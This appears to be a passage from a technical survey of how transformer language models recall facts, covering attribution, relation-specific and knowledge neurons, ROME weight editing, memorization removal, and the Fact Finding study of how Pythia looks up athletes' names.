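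### The Colosseum prompt, step by step

On the Colosseum prompt, Pythia-2.8b ranks "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Albania" is the right type of answer and "Rome" is related to the subject, as we would expect if the model summed separate contributions. One mixed head contributes more to "Rome" (1.11) than to "Italy" (0.96) from the subject's tokens alone.

The table uses invented numbers to show how such contributions can pick out one answer.

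| Token | Subject-driven heads | Relation-driven heads | Feedforward layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 6 | 1 | 3 | **10** |
| Rome | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Spain | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Niger | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

"Italy" ranks first overall because it is the only token that scores well on both the subject and the type, although it is not first in any column. The subject-driven heads give the highest score to "Rome", the relation-driven heads to "Spain", and the feedforward layers to "Niger".

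Without the feedforward layers, "Rome" would beat "Italy" by 8 to 7. The model therefore needs these layers to give the right answer, even though they favour Niger and Spain over Italy and contain no information about the Colosseum. Without the subject-driven heads, "Spain" and "Niger" would tie at 6 and "Italy" would fall to 4, because the information that the Colosseum is in Italy reaches the output only through those heads.

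### A fixed vector fitted to the layer's output

Lv and colleagues asked how much of a feedforward layer's output a fixed vector can account for. Their formula for GPT-2 small adds a fixed vector b to weighted copies of the layer's inputs, using the same weights for every prompt. If the formula is right, the layer applies one reusable function, and any part of its output that differs between countries is a rescaled copy of its input.

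To test the fit, they replaced the feedforward outputs in each layer with the fitted versions. The average score of the right capital was 13.08 in one version of the model and 13.15 in the other, and the predicted probabilities stayed close overall. They also put the error of the fit at around 1% of the output's length. That figure is probably too low, because they divided an error per entry by the length of the whole vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small. If they averaged the squared error over entries, as is usual, the error for the whole vector is about 28 times larger (the square root of 768), or some 27% for the layer that turns countries into capitals. That error could include a separate lookup entry for each country, although the test on the scores suggests that the model doesn't need much from it.

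A lookup table could also produce a vector like b. If the layer stored a separate push from each country to its capital, the fit would absorb the average of these pushes into b, which would then also point from countries towards capitals. Since each country appears in every sentence template, a random split of the prompts leaves every country in the fitting data, so a good fit on the remaining prompts is weak evidence that the fit would hold for new countries. A better test would hold out whole countries from the fitting data.

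Results in other models are mixed. The match between b and the direction from country to capital, measured in the plane of the two output vectors, was 0.88 in one layer of Llama-2-7B and 0.66 in GPT-2 Medium, the model used in the transplant experiment. In GPT-2 small, the match between b and the direction from product to developer was 0.64. In OPT-1.3B, on a prompt about England, b pointed from "England" towards "not" (0.78) and hardly towards "London" (0.1). Lv and colleagues describe London's gain there as a by-product of England's decline, but in the probabilities they report, "London" falls from 4.17% to 3.21% and "England" rises. They recommend examining each layer case by case.

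### Whether relation or subject comes first

According to Merullo's and Lv's groups, the country becomes readable at the last position, and a feedforward layer then turns it into the capital. Agarwal (2026) finds in *Relation Before Entity* that the relation takes effect at that position long before the country does.

The study covers Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-2, and eight kinds of prompt, from capitals and official languages to plurals and chemical symbols. At every other layer, Agarwal copied the whole state of the last token from one prompt into another. To test for the relation, he copied from a prompt about the language of France into one about its capital, and counted "French" as a success. To test for the subject, he copied from a prompt about the capital of Japan into one about the capital of France, and counted "Tokyo" as a success. The onset is the first tested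 layer where the success rate exceeds 40% both there and at the next tested layer.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Subject onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The order was the same at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the gap varied in size. For Llama-3.2-3B, it shrank from 12 layers to 4 at the strictest threshold.

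Another test copied the model's state from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. At the best middle layer of each model, 79% to 86% of the outputs were "French" or its equivalent, which is the new relation applied to the original subject, and at most 11% were "Japanese". The middle-layer state therefore carries the relation largely separately from any particular answer. In late layers, "Japanese" became the main output.

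In early and middle layers, copying the state at the country's position changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases, while copying the state at the last position changed it in about 2%. Agarwal concludes that the model has the information about the country from the start but moves it to the last position late.

*Paths Not Taken* (2025) uses a coarser method that does not resolve this order. It blocks attention to the subject's and the relation's tokens over windows of six layers, and finds that both kinds of information reach the last position between layers 10 and 20. The two accounts of the order could also both be true. Early decoding shows when the name of a country or a capital becomes readable as an output token, but a relation signal could be present well before that without resembling any token.

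Agarwal's results don't settle whether feedforward layers use offsets or lookup, because he copied the whole state, which mixes the contributions of attention and feedforward layers. An early relation signal could work as an offset, or it could determine which fact later attention heads fetch from the country's position, where a lookup has already taken place. The subject test's success in late layers is also limited evidence, since even copies from unrelated prompts overwrote the answer there in 92% to 97% of cases. By then, the state presumably already holds a finished answer.

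### Effects that attribution misses

Direct attribution credits the component that writes the answer into the last position, even if another component found it. If an early feedforward layer adds "Italy" to the representation of the Colosseum and a subject head later copies it to the end, the head gets all the credit. The 30% for feedforward layers in Pythia-2.8b therefore doesn't measure how much they contribute by looking up facts at the subject's position. Chughtai and colleagues assume that this lookup happens and study what comes after it.

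*Beyond Importance* (2026) measures how much a model's output changes when researchers swap a component's output between prompts. By this measure, the first feedforward layer mattered most of 24 groups of components in factual recall, though direct attribution ranked it only 11th. The effect of the swap fell from 0.214 to 0.081 when the two prompts shared a relation, but only to 0.172 when they shared a subject, so this layer seems to respond mainly to the relation. A later attention layer showed the opposite pattern. Attribution graphs try to trace the indirect routes by which a component can affect the output. *Circuit Tracing* builds these graphs by replacing the feedforward layers of an 18-layer model with more interpretable components, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

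Adding up all the feedforward layers, as the Pythia study did, can also hide small entries for individual countries under a large boost for the whole class. Neurons that serve a single relation would not show up in the sum either.

Even a perfectly uniform boost for all capitals would fit both accounts. If a model looks up Warsaw at the position of "Poland", the lookup also retrieves Kraków, the złoty and the Polish language. The boost would then raise Warsaw above these other facts about Poland.

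## Neuron removal and weight editing

Changing the weights is a more direct test than attribution. Removing a relation offset should make the model fail to recall many capitals at once, while removing the entry for Poland should affect only Poland's capital. Experiments have produced both patterns, partly because some researchers started from neurons that respond to a relation and others from neurons or weights tied to a single fact.

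### Neurons chosen by relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The twelve relations they studied included company to chief executive, star to constellation and person to father, but not capitals.

For each relation, they set aside 50 facts for testing and turned the rest into prompts such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". They kept the prompts that the model answered correctly and added four times as many prompts about other relations. Then they treated every neuron as a detector. They averaged its output over the tokens of each prompt and measured how well this average separated the relation's prompts from the others. The 3,000 best detectors counted as the relation's neurons. That is about 0.4%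 of the 835,584 candidates in the smaller model, and most of them were in the middle layers. (Llama's feedforward layers have three weight matrices, and the researchers counted each output of each matrix as a neuron, so some candidates are entries of the layer's output vector and not keys with values.)

This procedure cannot find a neuron that stores an entry for a single company, because such a neuron would be inactive on nearly all of the relation's prompts. The test on the 50 facts is more informative, because their subjects played no role in choosing the neurons. When Liu and colleagues set the 3,000 neurons to zero, accuracy on these facts fell clearly for most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference. So the effect carries over to new subjects, as we would expect from a relation offset. However, some of the chosen neurons may promote particular answers, and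 the test facts could share answers with the selection prompts, since a landmark can only be on one of seven continents.

Accuracy dropped to zero only for the step from landmark to country in the larger model. To see why other facts survived, Liu and colleagues varied the number of neurons they switched off in the smaller model from 10 to 50,000. Switching off 50 neurons reduced accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, while accuracy on people's occupations was still about 20% with 50,000 off. Across the twelve relations, the model got 103 test facts right without the top 1,000 neurons but wrong without the top 3,000. With only the additional 2,000 neurons switched off, it got just 25 of the 103 wrong, so most of these facts failed only when both groups were off.

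When many neurons each add a small amount to an answer's score, the answer can survive the loss of either of two groups of neurons but not of both. For example, if the right answer leads its closest rival by 5 points and each group contributes 3 points to that lead, removing one group leaves a lead of 2, while removing both puts the rival ahead by 1. Facts with a smaller lead fail after fewer neurons are removed, which may be why the facts that survived tended to be more common in a large public text collection that Liu and colleagues used as a stand-in for Llama's training data. The difference was statistically significant for the larger model (p = 0.03) but not for the smaller one (p = 0.11).

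Different relations can share neurons. In the smaller model, the relations for mother and father had 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons in common, though these two relations also share many subjects. Occupation and sports position shared 297 neurons even though they had almost no subjects in common. Removing the neurons for a person's sport damaged answers about the person's position, but removing the position neurons did not damage answers about the sport. Removing the constellation neurons also damaged answers about a landmark's continent in both models, though the link between these relations is less obvious.

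Removing one relation's neurons sometimes improved accuracy on other relations. In the smaller model, switching off the neurons for any one of five other relations improved accuracy on mothers. Removing the country neurons improved answers about continents in the 7-billion-parameter model but made them worse in the 13-billion-parameter one. Each relation had only 50 test facts, so one fact accounts for two percentage points of accuracy, and the small gains may be noise.

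Liu and colleagues chose the neurons using English prompts, but switching them off also lowered accuracy for most relations in translated prompts, so the neurons respond to more than English wording. The researchers conclude that the neurons focus on the relation and not on entities. Even if they do, they may not be a relation offset, because removing neurons that only signal the relation to later layers would cause the same errors.

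### Neurons chosen by fact

The opposite approach is older. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, studied BERT, a model that fills in blanks in a text. For each fact, they looked for the feedforward neurons that mattered most at the position of the blank. They raised one neuron's activation from zero to its actual value a and added up the effect on the probability P of the right answer:

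score = a × ∫₀¹ P′(αa) dα = P(a) − P(0)

The score therefore equals the drop in the answer's probability when this neuron alone is set to zero. To filter out neurons that respond to the wording, Dai and colleagues kept only those with high scores on most of the differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, which they called knowledge neurons.

Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Some drop was to be expected, since the score already measures the loss from removing each neuron. But about 70% of the probability remained, so these four or so neurons do not hold the whole fact.

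The overlap between facts' knowledge neurons points to a mixture of per-entity lookup and general relation offsets. Two facts of the same relation shared 1.23 knowledge neurons on average, and two facts of different relations shared 0.09. So nearly a third of a typical fact's neurons also served another fact of the same relation, although some of that overlap may come from facts with the same answer. To change a single fact, Dai and colleagues excluded the neurons shared by 10% or more of the relation's facts, then replaced the old answer with the new one in the remaining neurons' value vectors. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases. To erase a relation, they took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their value vectors to zero. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by between 37% and 141% on the four relations they tried to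 erase and by between 1% and 10% on other relations.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those". Neither stores a fact about the world, and both apply to any noun, so they are closer to a general rule than to an entry in a lookup table. Finding a few influential neurons is therefore weak evidence that a model stores a fact in them. Niu and colleagues report that changing these neurons mostly shifts probabilities and seldom changes the model's top answer. They argue that feedforward weights store patterns of which tokens to express, and that these patterns do not amount to knowledge.

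### Writing a new answer for one subject

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed the model's weights. They first used causal tracing to find the layers that matter. They added noise to the subject's token vectors, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, and then restored parts of the original computation one at a time. Restoring feedforward outputs at the last token of the subject's name recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 points for attention outputs there. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feedforward layers recall facts about the subject as the model reads the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies them to the last position.

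Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), builds on this hypothesis. It treats the layer's second weight matrix W as a memory that takes a whole vector of neuron activations k and returns the output Wk. This differs from the earlier picture, in which each neuron has its own key. An edit has three steps:

1. The key k\* is the vector of activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 short random texts that end with the subject.
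2. The value v\* is an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. Gradient descent finds it, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "[subject] is a".
3. A small change to W makes the layer return v\* for the key k\*.

The new matrix is

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*) (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

Here C records which activations tend to occur together in Wikipedia text. The added matrix is the product of one column and one row, hence "rank one". If another subject produces the activations k, the layer's output becomes

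W_new k = Wk + s(k) (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (C⁻¹k\*)·k / ((C⁻¹k\*)·k\*)

For the edited subject, s is 1 and the output is exactly v\*. For a subject with very different activations, s is close to 0 and the output hardly changes. The matrix C⁻¹ helps by giving less weight to activation patterns that most texts share.

In this formula, each subject receives the same vector, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by its own s. The edit would be a relation offset if s were 1 for every subject, but the choice of key makes it an entry for one subject. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) applies the same technique to the relation instead of the subject, in the fifth feedforward layer.

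### What an edit changes and leaves alone

Meng and colleagues tested the edit on false facts, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The table gives the results for 7,500 of them in GPT-2 XL. The fine-tuning column shows results from ordinary training of a single layer on the new fact, and the last column shows results from a version of Dai's method.

| Test | Unedited | ROME | Fine-tuning | Knowledge neurons |
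|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer beats the old one | 22.2% | 100% | 100% | 28.7% |
| The same with reworded prompts | 24.7% | 96.4% | 87.9% | 28.0% |
| Old answer still beats the new one for similar subjects | 78.1% | 75.4% | 40.4% | 72.9% |

The last row covers other subjects for which the old answer is true. ROME barely changed the results for these subjects. After the Curie edit, the model wrote that Curie had worked with "a fellow physician" but still placed the physicist Robert Millikan in astronomy. After fine-tuning, the model ranked the new answer above the true one for about 60% of these subjects, up from 22% before. Editing knowledge neurons had almost no effect in this model. Whether a change spreads to related entities thus depends heavily on the editing method.

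ROME's edits are also too narrow. An edit works in one direction only, so a new statement about the Space Needle leaves the reversed statement about Seattle unchanged. Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests of editing methods in which about 90% of edits held up under rewording but only about 50% carried over to facts that follow from them. For example, a model edited to place a person's studies at Harvard instead of Trinity College should also place them in Boston instead of Dublin. Niu and colleagues added a test with synonyms, because a model that associates dentists with toothache should also associate them with tooth pain. ROME failed this test and one for reversed facts.

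We'd expect an entry in a lookup table to fail in these ways. But ROME writes an entry by design, so the failures are better evidence about the edit than about how the model stored the original fact.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

If editing works because it overwrites the stored fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. Meng and colleagues reported such a match for averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked for the match fact by fact, using 652 facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside layers 4–9, which editors usually target.

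The edits worked regardless of the tracing results. At layer 6, ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible gain in the new answer's probability, and it achieved over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

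Hase and colleagues then tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing a known fact, where the fact's location should matter most. Tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points to the explained variation for any combination of task and editing method. They suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to do so. An edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't reject tracing, but they think it answers a different question, which is where the representations carry information about a fact.

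Algebra also guarantees part of ROME's success, because the formula always produces a matrix that returns v\* for k\* as long as the key is not zero. Experiments still have to test whether later layers turn v\* into the new answer and whether other subjects remain unaffected. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) notes that any linear transformation can work as a memory of keys and values, and applies the edit to several of them inside Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. *CounterMoral* (2026) uses ROME to change moral judgments in GPT-2 XL, editing the software's default layer without any tracing.

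### Removing the weight directions that few inputs use

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts weights by how many inputs depend on them, instead of choosing neurons for a fact or relation in advance. It uses curvature, which measures how sharply the model's error rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. A memorized passage can be very sensitive to a particular change in the weights, but other passages are sensitive to different changes. A change with a curvature of 100 for one input in a thousand and 0 for the rest has an average of 0.1, while a change with a curvature of 1 for every input has an average of 1. Across a large dataset, memorization should therefore appear in the directions of weight change with low average curvature.

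To estimate curvature for a weight matrix, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the matrix's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. They split the matrix into rank-one pieces, each pairing a main direction of the inputs with a main direction of the gradients, and estimated the curvature of each piece. They kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They edited only the two matrices that compute the neurons' activations, in feedforward layers 23 to 25 of the 32-layer OLMo-2 7B. The edit changes which inputs activate the neurons but not the value vectors.

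| Task | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting memorized training passages | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Facts from 26 relations | 74.9% | 64.4% | 86% |
| PopQA, questions answered from memory | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| TriviaQA, answered from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA, with the source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Arithmetic word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
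| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

Factual recall suffered much more than reading an answer from a supplied text, so the damage isn't a general loss of language ability. The damage also varied between relations: accuracy on a country's largest city or a band's lead singer changed by a few points, while accuracy on a company's chief executive fell by 78% relative to the original. Merullo and colleagues had ordered the relations roughly by how often their subjects and answers occur together in training text, and accuracy fell most for those whose subjects and answers rarely do. The edited model still completed "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

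This fits a model that recalls common facts through weights that many inputs share and rare ones through weights that few inputs use. A relation offset for capitals should survive the edit, because every question about a capital would use it. But Merullo and colleagues did not test for an offset, and they edited only three layers, so the surviving facts may also depend on entries in other layers. They caution that the deleted directions could hold precise computation instead of memorized items, which the drop in arithmetic might suggest. They also used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

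### Both patterns in one network

Removing neurons by relation and editing weights by entity can both succeed in the same network. For example, a layer might have three neurons. One responds to any question about capitals and adds 3 points to every capital. Another responds to Poland and adds 4 points to "Warsaw", and the third responds to China and adds 4 points to "Beijing". The country's own name always has 5 points. The table shows the scores for a question about Poland's capital, with the winner in bold.

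| Change to the layer | Poland | Warsaw | Kraków | Answer for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | **7** | 0 | Beijing |
| Capital neuron switched off | **5** | 4 | 0 | China |
| Poland neuron switched off | **5** | 3 | 0 | Beijing |
| Poland neuron rewritten to add 8 points to "Kraków" only | 5 | 3 | **8** | Beijing |

Switching off the capital neuron removes both capitals, which might suggest that the layer works with an offset, while altering the Poland neuron affects only Poland, which might suggest a table. Each conclusion would be right about the neuron tested, but not necessarily about the whole layer.

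Suppose instead that the layer has no neuron for Poland, and "Warsaw" gets its 4 points from the geometry of the vocabulary vectors. An editor can still change the weights so that the layer adds 8 points to "Kraków" whenever the subject is Poland. The scores are then 8 for "Kraków", 7 for "Warsaw" and 5 for "Poland". The edit succeeds because ROME adjusts the value until the new answer scores highest, wherever the old answer came from, and it creates the layer's first entry for Poland. Unlike editing, switching off neurons distinguishes the two networks, because only the original has a neuron whose removal makes the model lose Poland's capital and no other.

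## How a network looks up people with two-part names

An entry for Poland can use a key that matches a single token, but an entry for Michael Jordan has to combine two tokens because other people share each of his names.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda and colleagues tried to work out, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B looks up athletes with two-part names. They found the layers that do the lookup and ruled out two simple explanations of how those layers work, but they did not find the right one. Their study is still the most detailed evidence that feedforward layers store entities one by one.

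### Isolating the lookup layers

Each prompt gives one solved example, that Tiger Woods plays golf, and then asks for another athlete's sport. The Google DeepMind team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept about 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom Pythia 2.8B gave the right sport a probability above 50%. It was the smallest model that could do this for many athletes. The 50% threshold was meant to limit lucky guesses, but some may remain, since a model that picks one of three sports at random is right a third of the time.

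The researchers then simplified the model step by step, starting from the output. A few attention heads write the sport into the last position, and they mostly attend to the last token of the athlete's name. The most important is head 20 in layer 16. Multiplying its weights by the output vectors of "baseball", "basketball" and "football" gives three fixed directions, and the dot products with these directions act as a classifier that needs no training.

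| Version of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 100%, because of the filter |
| Sport read at the name's last token by the fixed classifier, at layer 16 | 98% |
| The same, but read after layer 6 | about 90% |
| Also without the rest of the prompt, and without attention from layer 2 onwards | 85% |
| Two-token names only, with layers 0 and 1 reduced to a sum of two name vectors | 86% |

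The last row covers only athletes whose first name and surname are one token each, so it can't be compared directly with the row above. For these athletes, attention in layers 0 and 1 copies the first name to the position of the surname. The input to layer 2 is then

x = a(first name) + b(surname) + constant

where a and b are two separate tables of vectors, so "Duncan" as a first name differs from "Duncan" as a surname. Feedforward layers 2 to 6, with about 50,000 neurons in total, turn this sum into a vector that reveals the sport. Later feedforward layers seem mainly to strengthen a sport that is already there.

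The lookup hardly depends on the question. Accuracy fell only slightly when the prompt contained just the athlete's name. Even in the full prompt, the name comes before the words "plays the sport of", so the early layers at the name's position can't use those words.

### Why name scores cannot simply add up

If the layers between x and the classifier were linear, the score for basketball would be the sum of a number for the first name and a number for the surname, and the model would classify someone as a basketball player if that sum passed a threshold. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. In this example with invented numbers, the threshold is 5.

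| | Jordan (5) | Duncan (2) |
|---|---|---|
| **Michael (1)** | 6 | 3 |
| **Tim (4)** | **9** | 6 |

Both real players pass with 6, but so does the invented Tim Jordan, with 9. Choosing other numbers doesn't solve the problem, because the two diagonals always have the same total:

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both scores on the left are above the threshold, at least one on the right must be above it too. In the example, lowering Tim Jordan's score to just under 5 without changing the real players' scores would raise Michael Duncan's to just over 7.

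This is harmless if the model doesn't need to recognize anyone called Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan. A surname that belongs to only one athlete also causes no trouble. So although an additive rule can't keep arbitrary combinations of names apart, it might still work for these 1,500 athletes. However, a linear classifier reads the sport poorly from x, which suggests that the model needs more than an additive rule.

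A single neuron can solve the problem for one person by computing a logical AND. If m is 1 when the first name is Michael and j is 1 when the surname is Jordan, a neuron that computes ReLU(m + j − 1) returns 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for everyone else. But a separate neuron for every known person would require many neurons, and the researchers expected the model to use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron to represent many features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) had already found compound words represented in this way in the early layers of Pythia models.

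### Testing one-step detection

The simplest hypothesis that involves superposition is that many neurons each compute an AND for many names. Each name would activate its own combination of neurons, which together would write all the facts the model has stored about the person into the residual stream. Google DeepMind researchers call this single-step detokenization, and all three of its predictions failed.

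Layers 2 to 6 appear to use each other's output rather than only reading the name tokens directly. The researchers cut the path between each pair of these layers by replacing what one passed to the other with an average, while leaving what each layer passed to the attention heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially when they cut paths from layer 2. The drop was clearer in the loss than in accuracy, since slightly weaker evidence often leaves the top answer unchanged.

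The hypothesis could still be true despite this result. Layer 2 might do something trivial that later layers depend on, such as doubling the surname's vector. Replacing its output with an average would then do damage even if the layers did not build on each other in any interesting way.

The second prediction is that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because the AND is the same whatever the fact. The researchers collected nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, including his sport, his team, his shirt number, his college's state and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over all athletes, one neuron at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each answer changed. Then they correlated the effects for every pair of facts. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year Jordan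 entered the NBA draft and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

The model does not seem to retrieve the facts about Jordan as a single unit. At the very least, each neuron contributes to only some of them. This result comes from one athlete, and removing neurons one at a time can be misleading if they compensate for each other.

For the third prediction, the researchers measured how much of the AND each neuron computes itself. They compared a neuron's average activation for Michael Jordan with its averages for other Jordans, other Michaels and everybody else:

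excess = Michael Jordan − other Jordans − other Michaels + everybody else

Suppose the four averages are 5 for Michael Jordan, 2 for other Jordans, 1 for other Michaels and 0.5 for everybody else. The surname then adds 1.5 and the first name adds 0.5, so a neuron that only adds up the two names would reach 0.5 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.5 for Michael Jordan. The actual average is 5, so the excess is 2.5. For a purely additive neuron, the excess would be zero.

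A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, so if the stream held only the sum of the two names, all of the excess would arise at the neuron's nonlinearity. For neurons that directly affect head 20 in layer 16, the median share that arose there was about 23%, so earlier layers had already computed most of the AND.

The researchers warn that the third test involved many subjective choices, although their results held up under different ones. Neurons that only amplify a sport found earlier would also fail the test, but the hypothesis in its pure form doesn't allow for such neurons, so failures still count against it.

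### Hashing before lookup

The second hypothesis is that the network works in two stages. The first layers would turn each name into a vector almost perpendicular to that of every other name, even one that shares a token. This resembles hashing in programming, which turns an input into an output that looks random. Later layers would look up the hashed name and write the person's attributes.

Hashing lets a neuron respond to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Tim Jordan or Michael Duncan. Take a neuron whose key is the sum of the vectors of all basketball players. If each person's vector is just the sum of the vectors for their name tokens, a neuron that responds to both players must also respond to at least one of the swapped names. Hashing avoids this by making the vectors for the swapped names unrelated to those of the two players. It requires no knowledge of people,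 and even a layer with random weights should do it reasonably well.

| Prediction of pure hashing | Result |
|---|---|
| Nobody can read the sport in the hashing layers, then accuracy jumps | Accuracy on unseen athletes rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step from layer 4 to layer 5 |
| Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger layer outputs, already in layer 1 |
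| Layer outputs stop being a sum of two name parts | Layers 2 to 6 were about 60–70% of the way to losing the additive structure |

For the first test, the researchers trained a linear classifier on 80% of the athletes and tested it on the rest, using ten random splits. For the second, they combined all the first names and surnames in their data, which produced mostly names of people who don't exist. A few of these names may belong to real people, but spot checks suggested that this made little difference.

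The third test uses the equation that ruled out the additive rule. If a layer f is linear, f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) equals f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan), and the researchers measured how far the layers departed from this. The departure was smaller in the residual stream than in the layer outputs, which makes sense because the original sum stays in the stream. In the stream, it rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. The trained layers broke the additive structure more than randomly initialized ones did. This supports hashing, but layers that did something else could also break the structure.

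Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the pure hashing hypothesis is false but that a partial version may be true. In that version, early layers mostly hash names but also add some information about the athlete's sport, which later layers reinforce. The researchers expected something like this because any training after hashing emerged would push early layers to favour the names the model knows.

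The partial version is hard to test because it is compatible with almost any result, including both a smooth and a sudden rise in accuracy. One experiment that seemed to support it illustrates the difficulty. The researchers removed from each athlete's vector the part that was a linear combination of the other athletes' vectors. There were about 1,500 other athletes, and the residual stream had 2,560 dimensions. A layer 5 neuron that responds to baseball players still separated them from other athletes using what remained, with a score of about 60%, where 50% is chance. This looked like evidence that the neuron uses information unique to each player.

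Suppose each baseball player's vector is a shared baseball direction plus a lot of noise. Because of the noise, the other players' vectors may not fully capture the shared direction, so removing them from one player's vector could leave part of that direction behind. The neuron could then respond to this remainder without encoding anything about the individual player.

### The baseball neuron

That neuron is the clearest single component in the study. It responds more strongly to a random baseball player than to a random athlete from another sport 89.3% of the time (an ROC AUC of 0.893). Head 20 in layer 16 reads the neuron's output and raises the score of "baseball".

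Setting the neuron to its average activation raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, and setting it to zero raised the loss to 0.559. If the loss is the usual negative log probability, the typical probability of the right sport fell from about 85% to 75% with the average and to 57% with zero. This one neuron out of 50,000 therefore matters a lot, but the model can still often name the sport without it.

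The neuron partly amplifies information from earlier layers. Its key and value have a cosine similarity of 0.456, so the key responds to some of what the value adds. To test whether the neuron does more than amplify, the researchers removed three directions linked to baseball from its key. Its score for detecting baseball players fell only from 88.7% to 83%, so most of that ability does not depend on those directions. The neuron also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" in Wikipedia text, so it isn't a pure baseball detector.

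A lookup for sports doesn't need a separate value for each athlete, because only three answers exist. Many athletes can share the value that promotes baseball, and the memory of who plays baseball is then in the keys and in the layers that prepare their input. In the removal experiments, removing the baseball neuron therefore damages the answers for many players at once, as we'd expect with a relation offset, even though its layers look up individual names. Countries could not share a value this way in a lookup for capitals, because each country has its own answer.

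### Is there any structure left to find?

After these failures, Google DeepMind's researchers asked what an explanation of a lookup table could look like. On a finite list of names, they point out, you can write any neuron exactly as a table. For example, a neuron might output

3 × (is LeBron James) + 1 × (is Aaron Judge) + …

where each bracket is 1 for that person and 0 for anyone else. A layer's output is a sum of such tables, and so is the network's. Training has found tables whose sum is high for the right sport and low for the others. This description is complete, but it is just the list of athletes and their sports in another form.

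The same method works for a network that classifies images, but a better description is often available. A neuron that responds to images with a vertical edge on the left has a table with thousands of entries, and "vertical edge on the left" summarizes them. No such summary exists if a network has purely memorized athletes' sports, because a visible feature that predicted the sport would also let the network guess the sport of new athletes. The network may still contain general features, such as "first name is George", but they don't determine the answer. Halfway through the network, a researcher can also expect to find a rough version of the answer, because each layer has added part of it.

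The argument is convincing for pure memorization, but recalling an athlete's sport is not entirely memorization. A linear classifier given only the athlete's last name token predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess. Names may also reveal cultural background, which correlates with sport. Nanda and colleagues doubt that such clues could come close to the model's accuracy. This seems right, but the clues could still explain part of the smooth rise in the early layers.

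A lookup table can be readable even without general features. For example, a network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to understand. The researchers accept this but consider such a network very inefficient, and they see no reason why training should prefer a readable solution. They also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels and found them no easier to interpret, but left out the details because the results were uniformly negative.

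In a later review, Nanda called the study's results fairly negative but counted its circuit analysis among the work on factual recall he trusts most. The researchers recommend treating the early layers as a black box that produces a "multi-token embedding" and studying how later layers use this embedding. A multi-token embedding is a vector for a whole name that works like the token vector of a single word.

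The study also covers only one model and one type of fact with three possible answers, and it includes only athletes for whom the model already gave the correct sport. The test data contain 1,500 facts, while the five layers have about 50,000 neurons, so many explanations could fit the same measurements. The layers also store many things besides sports.

### Other models and later studies

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) repeats part of the analysis on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. The sport became much easier to read between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in the other two. Unlike in Pythia, attention heads after layer 2 also affected how readable the sport was, so combining the name and looking it up may be less separate in these models.

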